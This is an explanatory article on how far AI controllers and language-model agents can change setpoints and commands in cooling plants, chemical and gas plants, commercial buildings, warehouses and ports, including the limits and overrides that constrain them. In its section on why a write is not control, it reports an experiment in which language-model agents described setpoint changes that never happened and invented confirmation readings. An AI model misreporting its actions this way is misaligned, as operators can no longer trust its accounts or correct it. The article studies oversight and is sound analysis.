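# How quickly AI agents are gaining write access to physical infrastructure

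## What write access to infrastructure means

Power grids, waterworks, cooling plants, ports and railways run on control systems, which are computers that monitor equipment and send it commands. An AI system has write access to infrastructure when its output can change what that equipment does, for instance by opening a valve, slowing a pump or setting a new target temperature. An AI system that only receives measurements has read access. The difference matters for AI risk because a system without write access would have to persuade people or break in before it could cause physical harm. Whether AI still lacks write access depends on what counts as "AI", "access" and "infrastructure".

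### From sensor to business network

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of water in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker, makes the correction. Then the sensor measures again. This cycle takes milliseconds in some loops and minutes in others.

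In much of industry, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment. Control loops can also be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another. Operators monitor and command equipment across a site or region through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which sits above the PLCs. In one NIST example, a control centre collects readings from its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints when needed.

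The rest of these definitions use an invented example, an office building cooled by chilled water. A chiller cools the water, pumps send it through the building, and it comes back warmer. The setpoint for water leaving the chiller is 7 °C, and the building's engineers permit anything from 6 to 9 °C.

The Purdue model is the usual way to map such a system. It sorts devices and networks into layers by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI is already used in OT or might be used. The table follows that document and adds a column for the chilled-water plant.

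| Purdue level | What belongs there | In the chilled-water plant | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer in the pipe, valves, pump motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The controller that holds the water at 7 °C | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
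| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operators' screens | The screen where an operator can type 8 °C | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Years of temperature and power records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Energy bills, repair orders | AI agents and language models for business processes, analysis of OT data |

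CISA and its partners placed machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the OT network. Most of the uses they list stop at reading or advising. Balancing loads and maintaining a safe state, both at level 1, come closest to acting. (The same document advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.)

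The layer where a model runs does not determine what it can change. A model in a distant data centre can move a valve if someone has built an access path, which is a route for its output to reach the controller, while a model inside a PLC may only flag odd readings.

Operator access normally lets a person change values, such as a temperature or a pump speed, and turn equipment on or off. Engineering access also lets them change the control program that uses those values, typically from a workstation set aside for the purpose. For example, an operator can move the chilled-water setpoint from 7 to 8 °C. Someone with engineering access can also change how the controller responds to that setpoint, which pump starts first, or whether the setpoint is limited to 6 to 9 °C.

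A safety interlock is an independent protection that stops or limits equipment regardless of the controlling software's commands. In the chilled-water plant, one might stop the compressor when the water is close to freezing, because ice can burst the chiller's tubes. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have a more formal version, the safety instrumented system. When the process crosses a threshold, this system uses its own sensors and logic to bring it to a safe state. Designers historically kept these systems physically separate from the control system, according to NIST, but some modern ones communicate with it. Interlocks therefore vary in independence from plant to plant.

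### Five levels of access

Suppose the evening turns cool. The building needs less cooling, so water at 8 °C would be cold enough and would take less electricity to chill. An AI system's level of access determines how it can respond.

At the *read* level, the AI receives temperature, flow and power readings. It may use them to forecast tomorrow's demand, but it does not recommend a setpoint or send anything to the chiller.

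At the *advise* level, the agent recommends raising the water temperature from 7 °C to 8 °C, and the operator decides whether to enter the new value. If the operator is away, the water stays at 7 °C.

Write access begins at the level of *act on approval*, where the software prepares the change, the operator presses a button to accept it, and the software itself writes 8 °C to the controller.

At the *act within limits* level, the AI changes the setpoint without anyone approving each change. For example, it writes 8 °C at six in the evening, 7.5 °C at breakfast and 6.5 °C before a hot afternoon. Engineers set the allowed range of 6 to 9 °C in advance, and separate software enforces it. If the AI requests 9.5 °C, the software rejects the request and the setpoint stays where it was.

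At the *act freely* level, the AI can write 9.5 °C or 12 °C without approval, and nothing else enforces a range. The interlock against freezing still works, but the only other check is someone noticing that the offices are warm.

Advising and acting on approval look nearly alike to the operator, since a person decides in both cases. But a system that acts on approval already has a working channel from the model to the equipment, so an owner who no longer wants to approve each action may be able to remove that step in the settings. With an advisory system, someone would first have to build the channel.

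The test that separates the levels is similar to one that Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. They graded AI systems that help run online services by the strongest thing each system did without a new human decision. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that summarises what people hand it, but by this test it gains no authority to write. Of the 22 systems built on language models that they examined, 14 gave advice, six investigated with read-only access and two could write, both within restricted sets of actions. The proportions don't carry over from IT services to physical plant, but in both settings a count of AI systems in operations can be much higher than the number with write access.

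Other authors have their own scales, and the same number means different things on each. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, a level 4 system takes reversible actions approved in advance. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a level 4 agent turns to its user only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs an approval. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software security, level 4 is full autonomy, where people learn of an action afterwards or not at all. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's "level 4" without knowing which scale it refers to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts the important border between approving each action and setting limits in advance, described above as acting on approval and acting within limits. It attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over which of the two people mean.

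A limit of this kind is only as effective as its enforcement. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, a commercial-grade system of the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms dry. For every command, a software layer outside the agent checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step, the hourly total, the cumulative total and the waiting time were acceptable. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Of those 25, 15 named a setpoint that was off limits in that run (the chilled-water setpoint in 11 cases), nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step.

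The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the agents were not disobeying instructions. The plant's own documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water along with the supply air, and the agents tried to adjust whatever they knew to be connected to the goal. If the limits had existed only as a sentence in the agents' instructions, no technical barrier would have kept the agents within them, however well they behaved.

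The level of access also doesn't specify what the AI can affect. One AI may adjust a single building's water temperature within limits, while another may change a power station's control program, but only with approval. A full description of write access therefore includes the level, what the AI can change (a setpoint, a command or a program) and the process that depends on it.

### Four kinds of automation

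Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as running the compressor harder if the water is above 7 °C. Most PLC programs work this way. They don't learn, so the same readings produce the same response until someone rewrites the program.

A mathematical optimiser searches for the settings that minimise some quantity, such as the electricity bill, using equations that describe the plant and a list of constraints. Model predictive control, a common form, repeats the calculation at short intervals using a forecast of the next few hours. People supply the model and the objective.

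A learned controller is a narrow machine-learning system trained to run one process by choosing its settings. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions in a simulator, on recorded data or on the plant itself, and learns to favour those that score higher. No one writes the controller's rules, and they are hard to work out from the trained system.

A language-model agent is a general-purpose AI model that pursues a task by calling software tools over many steps. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers created these agents by adding memory, access to outside information and the ability to call other programs to models trained to predict the next word. Researchers have tried agents at several levels of control. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Song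 and colleagues in which a language model received a heating and cooling system's sensor readings at each time step and chose a thermostat or fan setting. In other designs from the same review, the model reads events from a production line and sends schedules to an existing automation system below it.

All four could write 8 °C to the chilled-water setpoint, and the PLC would respond identically. They differ in what else they can do. A learned controller whose only output is a temperature may choose a bad one, but it can't change anything else. A language-model agent can attempt any action its tools expose, including actions its owners never thought of as part of the job. The kinds can also be combined. An agent may set the objective for an optimiser, or write a PLC program that then runs for years as fixed automation with no AI present.

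Official definitions of AI do not follow these distinctions. CISA and its partners count ladder logic, the classic way to program a PLC, and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn, although they aimed their advice chiefly at machine learning and language models. By that definition, nearly every factory has had AI in control for decades. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) summarises a different definition, from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). It lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that make a system AI, and systems for improving mathematical optimisation among those that fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the same guidelines accept optimising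 a cost function as a possible objective of an AI system. Whichever side is right, a utility that replaced an optimiser with a learned controller of equal authority could go from having no AI systems to having one without any change in what its software can do to the pumps.

A count can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making language models look more established in control than they are. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Thirty-two of them dealt with building simulation. Four reached a pilot, and none reported sustained use in operation. Optimisers and learned controllers remained more common for fast control. A single figure for "AI in building control" that pooled all of these would mostly reflect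 either the older methods or the simulations, depending on how the work was counted.

### Why a write is not control of the process

When software reports that it has written 8 °C to the controller, several things can still keep the water at 7 °C.

Many building controllers rank incoming commands by priority and obey the highest. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) illustrates this with the lighting controls of a teaching building, where a device can accept and confirm a write while a higher-priority value still controls the lights. The paper therefore separates three facts: the device supports writing, it processed a particular write, and that write determines the physical result.

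The value may also not last. A supervisory program that sends out setpoints on a schedule will replace the AI's 8 °C with its own 7 °C at the next update. An interlock can stop the chiller, and the setpoint then has no effect until someone restarts the chiller. An operator who dislikes the result can type the old value back in.

Physical systems also limit how much an agent can change. In the plant that Joo and Kim used, raising the supply-air setpoint by 1 °C warmed the test chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. Moving the setpoint across its full permitted range of 6 °C therefore changed the chamber temperature by only about 1 °C. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity they were aiming at into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, which is control in the ordinary sense, though slow and limited.

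In at least four runs of the same experiment, agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened. One agent issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes during that time, inventing confirmation readings for four of them. An AI's own account is poor evidence of a write, so published descriptions of AI control need checking against the controller's records where those exist.

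A write can still do harm despite these protections. Re-entering the old value restores the setpoint immediately, but the process may take hours to recover, and some processes never do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that commits code to a repository, which someone can undo, with one that issues control commands to an industrial chemical process, which the paper treats as irreversible. Engineering access weakens several of the protections, because an engineer can often edit the priority rules, the schedules and the permitted range. It weakens interlocks less, to the extent that they really are separate.

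### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI has no access to infrastructure may mean any of three things.

The broadest version of the claim is that no AI can change physical infrastructure. One confirmed case of a learned controller sending commands to equipment in service would refute it. Fixed automation would not count as AI here, because including it would make the claim trivially false. Whether optimisers count depends on the definition of AI.

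A narrower version of the claim is that no language-model agent can write to physical infrastructure. Most current worry about loss of control, where an AI system acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it, centres on these general-purpose systems. Evidence against this version has to show that the model's own output reached the equipment, since many products that include a language model use it only to explain what an older controller is doing. The equipment also has to be infrastructure, which rules out a research plant with a test chamber because no town depends on it.

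The narrowest claim about write access is that no AI has unsupervised authority over an essential service such as electricity, drinking water or transport. An AI that runs any number of pumps within limits while operators watch would not disprove this claim. A counterexample would need an AI that makes changes to a service people depend on, without anyone approving each change and without anyone able to notice and intervene in time. The last condition is the hardest to establish from published accounts, which usually name a supervisor but rarely include how quickly the supervisor could act.

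If the broadest version were true, the other two would be too. The reverse does not hold, because the narrowest version could be true even if AI were changing infrastructure at thousands of sites.

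## Cooling plants, factories and buildings: AI begins to act, 2016 to 2026

If the cooling plant of a large data centre counts as infrastructure, AI has been changing physical infrastructure since at least 2018, and the broadest of these claims, that no AI can do so, is false. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, announced that a machine-learning system was adjusting the cooling at several Google data centres without a person approving each change. In 2016 the same project had only produced recommendations.

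### Google's data centres

Data centres remove the heat their servers produce with much the same equipment as office buildings, including pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which shed heat outdoors by evaporating water. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, gave three reasons why engineers' rules control this equipment imperfectly. The machines interact with one another and with the weather in ways that standard formulas often miss, nobody can write a rule for every situation, and a model tuned to one site may not fit another.

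Google already had years of readings from thousands of sensors. The team used them to train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same quantity. This ensemble predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could rule out settings that would push the plant past its operating limits.

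In a live test, the 2016 system's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. The data centre's total overhead, which is all the energy used beyond its computers, including cooling, fell by 15%. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. The system was therefore at the advise level, even though Google's graph of the test marks the periods when "ML Control" was on.

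The operators themselves prompted the next step. They had picked up some new habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The system that Google built in response repeats a loop every five minutes:

1. It pulls a snapshot of the cooling plant, from thousands of sensors, into the cloud.
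2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations in which it has low confidence and any that break a list of safety constraints written by the operators. From what remains, it picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The cloud sends those settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.
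5. If the AI violates a safety constraint anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode whenever they like, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

The local check in the fourth step runs at the site, outside the AI, and keeps the AI's actions within limits set by the operators. In 2018 Google deliberately kept those limits narrow, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

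Savings began at 12% when automatic control started and reached about 30% nine months later. Google's graph of this improvement begins in September 2017, so the system had probably been in control for most of a year before the public heard of it. Google's own 2016 figure of 40% came from switching the recommendations on and off at one site, while its own 2018 figure of 30% compares cooling efficiency with historical performance before AI control. The lower figure therefore does not mean that automatic control did worse than advice.

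Specialists disagree about what to call the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. The two methods can be hard to tell apart, as a second Google project from the same year shows. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) has predictive control in its title but describes the software that regulated temperature and airflow on a live server floor as a reinforcement-learning agent. The label makes little difference to write access, because in both projects software that had learned from data chose the settings and the plant applied them.

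### Two chiller plants on alternating days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane Technologies tried it on two working chiller plants, one cooling several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

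The learned controller and Trane's ordinary rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site, which gave both a similar mix of weather and demand. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

Every five minutes the learned controller took in 50 measurements and had about a minute to decide. At one of the sites it chose 12 settings, including the chillers' water temperatures (from 40 to 52 °F, or about 4 to 11 °C), the water flow through the cooling towers' circuit, and how many chillers, pumps and towers to run. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use and other consequences of each over the next 15 minutes. When the networks disagreed about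 a combination, the software treated the prediction as uncertain and lowered that combination's score.

In 5% of decisions, the controller picked at random among promising but uncertain combinations instead of choosing the one that looked best, so that it could collect data to learn from. It made a decision every five minutes, so it carried out about 14 of these small experiments on each day it controlled an occupied building.

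The software could guarantee that its settings stayed within 59 limits, such as a maximum water temperature for a chiller. Another 24 limits applied to the resulting readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, which the software could only predict. Both the learned controller and Trane's rules sometimes broke these limits, in some cases because people had set them too tight.

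The limits were hard to write down. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some constraints contradicted each other and left the AI no permitted action, in which case the ordinary rules took over. When the team noticed the ordinary controller doing useful things that the AI was forbidden to do, it worked with Trane to relax those constraints. The permitted range therefore changed during the trials, as people learned which actions they had meant to allow.

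A miscalibrated thermometer showed another weakness of such limits, which is that they depend on the sensor being accurate. At times the controller aimed to deliver the warmest water the rules allowed, 45 °F on the plant's main sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor recorded 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was, because the water stayed within the limit on the main sensor. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water warmer than the limit allowed.

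Hand-written rules, not the AI, decided how many chillers to run, because switching one off commits the plant for about two hours. The team also kept the order in which chillers start, which has effects that last for weeks, entirely out of the AI's control.

The controller's outputs were in effect commands, although the paper calls them "recommendations". Trane's rules ran each plant by default, and the AI's settings had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. After that, they took effect without anyone approving them, although the building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a setting before passing it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action. The developers and Trane could each also turn the AI off by hand, but only Trane could then turn it back on.

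The AI used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Trane had tuned its rules to prepare the sites, so they were a stronger baseline than those in an average building. The AI saved most in cool weather and at low load, when spare equipment capacity gave it more options.

These figures are smaller than Google's 30% but more informative, because two controllers ran the same plant in the same season. They also come from whole chiller plants, whereas earlier experiments with reinforcement learning in office buildings had controlled a single room or floor. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns against extrapolating from such demonstrations. Still, the figures come from two trials of three months each, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats as field experiments,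 not as a lasting rollout.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In January 2022, a learned controller took over part of a chemical plant in the city of Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested it with the chemical company JSR on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The column extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

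The difficult part was controlling two valves. Together they had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, keep the product pure, and use as much waste heat as possible so that the plant could buy less steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly cooling the column. Conventional automation had failed at this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand, around the clock.

Yokogawa's controller set the valve openings itself, which gave it more direct write access than the AI had in most of the cooling systems, where it largely chose target values and left conventional control loops to reach them. But the controller ran only a very small part of the process. The plant's main control system still managed the rest, and the existing interlocks, emergency shutdown and fire protection stayed in place.

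The developers gave the controller authority in stages. It first learned on a simulator that they had built from the plant's design data. The companies then compared its choices with past operating records and live readings, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how operators, for a while, typed its proposed valve settings into the control system. After that, the software acted directly for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

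Yokogawa reported that people basically needed only to monitor the AI, but the staff remembered a more nervous month. Operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. They had the means to stop it, and by the staff's account the plant could have gone back to normal operation. But they asked first, and operators who don't feel entitled to use an off switch will be slower to use it.

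After the trial and a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it, and a later case study describes it as a routine part of operations. The column used 40% less steam than it had under manual control. The company's accounts disagree on whether the model was replaced. According to the 2023 announcement, the AI was robust enough that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, but the case study reports that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022. The evidence that learned control lasted is therefore stronger than the evidence that one trained model kept working after the plant changed.

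Yokogawa called this the first use of reinforcement learning to control a chemical plant directly. It based the claim on its own market survey and, later, on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Neither would have found a company that had done the same thing without announcing it.

In October 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced a larger deployment, in which several coordinated controllers using the same algorithm were running acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). The announcement calls them "AI agents", but they are learned controllers, not language-model agents. Acid gas removal uses a chemical called an amine to strip carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. The plant introduced the controllers in three phases, again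 after simulator training and with the existing safety functions in place, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Cook (2025) gives the results as 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

A gas plant is much closer to what most people mean by infrastructure than a rubber maker's column is. In under four years, the same algorithm went from controlling two valves at the rubber maker to controlling the core of a processing unit at the gas plant.

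### Buildings that a vendor's cloud controls

In commercial buildings, the important change was in how many buildings AI controlled. BrainBox AI, a Canadian company launched in 2019 and acquired by Trane in January 2025, connects to a building's existing control system over the internet and runs its heating and cooling from the cloud. David Calado Varela, the company's control and safety manager, describes how the software is introduced in *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI's data architecture*. For a week or two it only collects data. Then the company switches on what it calls write-back mode, at first with a fixed schedule and later with the AI choosing settings as conditions change.

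From then on, the system sends commands to water equipment such as boilers and chillers every minute, and to air equipment such as fans and dampers every five minutes, day and night. No one approves the individual commands, but they are checked by a second program and against a set of standard heating and cooling rules before they reach the building. If something goes wrong, the system returns control to the building. Calado Varela gives the example of a building that falls to 10 °C overnight because all its equipment is off. The software raises an alert and releases the equipment, the building's own controls start the heating, and the AI resumes once the temperature has recovered. Company staff also keep watch at all hours in case the automatic checks fail.

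The AI is acting within limits, but they are weaker than Google's in one respect. Google's data centres check each command on site with software that the operators control, whereas most of the checks Calado Varela describes belong to BrainBox AI.

People in the building can still overrule BrainBox AI. BACnet, a common communication standard for building equipment, has 16 priority levels, with 1 the highest, and BrainBox AI usually writes at priority 9. A technician who wants a fan off for repairs can stop it at priority 8, and it stays off until the technician clears that command. AI control then resumes automatically, because it is the commercial product's default. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume after a manual shutdown.

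In Orange's *BrainBox AI to cut commercial real estate emissions*, an undated interview, a member of BrainBox AI's sales engineering staff says that more than 15,000 buildings in 70 cities work this way. BrainBox AI reports over 2,000 buildings for its cloud building management system, a separate product. Both counts are the company's own, and neither shows how many of the buildings have write-back switched on at a given moment or how many are small shops rather than towers. They do suggest that learned control of heating and cooling is an ordinary commercial service, which one vendor alone supplies to thousands of buildings.

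Trane Technologies' *What is a Smart Building?* reports that AI-powered controls in 600 Dollar Tree stores saved almost 8 million kilowatt-hours and over $1 million, or roughly 13,000 kilowatt-hours and $1,700 a store. The same page says upgrades at 55 Water Street, a huge New York office complex, have cut energy use by over 60% since 2010. BrainBox AI did not exist for most of the 2010s, so its software can account for only part of that cut. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) reports that the software reduced energy use by nearly 15% at three of Amazon's grocery warehouses, and that the companies planned to extend it to more than 30 further sites.

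Independent tests of comparable products have had less favorable results. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which looks after federal buildings, tried software from another vendor, Nantum AI, in a Las Vegas courthouse. Machine learning predicted when the building's electricity demand would peak, and fixed rules then changed air temperatures, fan pressures and, in some events, the chilled-water setpoint. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) found that the software cut energy use by 4.3% in a building that was already efficient, but that more people complained of being too hot or too cold. At one point the software set the air pressure so low that rooms turned muggy and staff had to override it. The building's maintenance team eventually asked for the software to be disabled. GSA concluded that courtrooms were a poor place to try it because they have strict air-conditioning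 requirements, and that first-generation systems of this kind probably need a human in the loop.

Installation took 17 weeks. Calado Varela says BrainBox AI can take on hundreds of buildings a day once it has mapped their equipment. The two figures are for different products, and the mapping may be most of the work, but forecasts of how fast AI control could spread would differ greatly depending on the figure used.

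*Operator-in-the-Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building Evaluation* (Myer, 2025) describes an earlier GSA test in which software advised the staff of a federal building in Newark, New Jersey, but could not change anything itself. The software sent 29 alerts about rising electricity demand, each calling for action within 15 minutes. The staff could not act on them in time and had them turned off after about 90 days. They coped well with 14 planned reductions in demand, for which they had a day's notice.

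Google's operators had also found that carrying out their software's advice took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted the savings without the manual work. The Newark staff struggled with the 15-minute deadline but still preferred to make the decision themselves, even though the vendor sold an automatic version. The inconvenience of carrying out advice by hand pushes owners towards giving software write access, but not all of them do so.

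A building connection set up for one kind of AI can also serve another. BrainBox AI sells an assistant called ARIA, which uses a large language model to answer questions about a building's equipment and energy use. BrainBox AI advertises that customers can also assign ARIA simple tasks, such as adjusting heating and cooling schedules and setpoints. ARIA requires the company's learned controller because it builds on that system's connection to the building. Wherever the controller is running, much of the engineering that a language-model agent would need is therefore already in place, although the advertised feature is not evidence that a language model has changed the temperature in any particular building.

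Trane is still developing the underlying controllers. In August 2026 Trane Technologies (2026) described a new controller that plans ahead using a neural model of how a building warms and cools. It saved up to 19% in early testing, and the company planned to follow with field trials.

### Slow processes with a way back

AI has had limited authority to act since 2018, first over cooling and then over a few industrial processes and thousands of buildings. This was easier to allow because the processes change slowly. The temperature of a large volume of chilled water changes little in five minutes, so a bad setting mostly wastes some electricity before the next cycle or an operator corrects it. The software could also change only a short list of settings, and no published account describes a controller that could rewrite the plant's control program.

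Switching back from the AI was also easy, because the ordinary rules that had run the cooling plants before it were still available. In Yokkaichi, people would have to go back to working two valves by hand. That is harder, and it depends on the plant keeping operators who remember how.

The argument that slow physics and easy fallback limit the risk is weaker for a gas plant, where a process upset can involve toxic gas, though Fadhili has separate shutdown systems for that reason. The argument also weakens as one vendor connects more buildings. A technician can overrule the AI on a single fan from inside the building, but if the vendor's software sent the same bad setting to thousands of buildings at once, someone in each would have to notice it, unless the vendor's own checks caught it first.

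## Warehouses, ports and vehicles: AI directs the movement of goods and people, 2018 to 2026

Operators of a chiller plant have minutes or hours to notice a bad setting. A truck at highway speed covers almost 30 metres every second, which is too fast for anyone to approve each steering and braking action, so either the AI drives without asking for approval or a person drives.

A system that directs a whole fleet, container terminal or warehouse counts as infrastructure, because a fault in it can stop a flow of goods or people. This can be fleet software, which decides which vehicle goes where and when. It can also be the driving software on board if a whole fleet shares it, because one change then affects every vehicle. A single driverless vehicle doesn't count, because another can do its work if it breaks down. The same goes for a robot that a utility buys to maintain its power lines.

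### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon announced in June 2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 facilities. The company has 1.5 million workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). Most of the robots only carry things. In a typical storage warehouse, a low robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and takes it to a workstation, where a person picks out the item.

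In the same announcement, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that it said would coordinate the robots' movements and improve their travel time by 10%. *DeepFleet* (2025), the technical paper by Amazon Robotics, describes a more modest role, in which the model predicts how the robots will move as they carry out tasks issued by a central coordinator.

DeepFleet is a set of four neural networks trained on records of real warehouse traffic. The most accurate one was trained on about 5 million robot-hours. It predicts a robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning, unloading or waiting, from data on that robot, its 30 nearest neighbours, and nearby shelves and floor locations. It does this for every robot on the floor, a simulator applies the predicted actions, and the cycle repeats until it has forecast the next 60 seconds.

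The researchers tested the networks on seven warehouse floors left out of the training data. The best network predicted the severity of congestion much better than the positions of individual robots. Its estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%, but its predicted paths were almost 9 metres from the real ones on average.

Amazon's accounts conflict on whether the company already uses DeepFleet's forecasts to direct robots. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* reports that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency, but ends by describing congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The paper also treats warehouse applications as work in progress. Neither the announcement nor the article explains how Amazon measured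 the 10% gain.

The accounts would be consistent if the existing planning software used DeepFleet's forecasts but still issued the orders itself. DeepFleet would then have a limited form of write access without sending commands, because the planner would automatically act on its forecasts unless the planner's own rules prevented that, whereas an operator could ignore them. Software was already directing Amazon's robots before DeepFleet. Amazon Science notes that the fleet uses all its available computing time to optimise its plans, so the older system is at least partly a mathematical optimiser.

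Amazon has published less about what stops a robot from hitting something. The paper mentions a live controller that decides which robot goes first when two are headed for the same spot, but this doesn't protect people. Proteus, a newer model that moves heavy carts, can navigate around employees in open areas, according to Amazon, which requires it to detect and avoid people whatever its task. Amazon doesn't say in its announcement whether this protection is independent of the other software, as a safety interlock would be.

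People still do most of the handling of individual items. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites an Amazon executive as saying that only a few thousand robot arms can grasp goods or packages. It also reports that Vulcan, an arm that takes items from crowded shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (about 91%) between January and March 2025. For another 19% or so of requests, the software could not plan a way to pick up the item and passed the job to a person. That can mean an extra trip for the whole set of shelves, which adds to the traffic that DeepFleet is designed to predict.

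In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms and was already in testing at a site in South Carolina. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, described it as a future core technology for same-day delivery, but an update to the article shows that Amazon had stopped using it by 25 February 2026. A count of AI systems based on launch announcements would therefore include a system that is no longer in use.

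### Container terminals

Container terminals are closer to the usual meaning of infrastructure, since much of a country's trade may pass through a few of them. Cranes lift containers off a ship, vehicles carry them to stacks, and planning software tracks each container and assigns the moves. A terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles in 1993, long before modern machine learning, so an automated terminal isn't necessarily controlled by AI.

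More recent projects put driverless trucks on terminal roads. Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, ordered a third batch in 2026 to bring its fleet to 100, according to Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026). That total includes trucks on order, not just those already moving containers. Laem Chabang in Thailand is also bringing driverless trucks and AI to its Terminal D as part of an investment of more than 20 billion baht, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). A driverless truck has to steer and brake without approval, so these trucks act on their own within limits.

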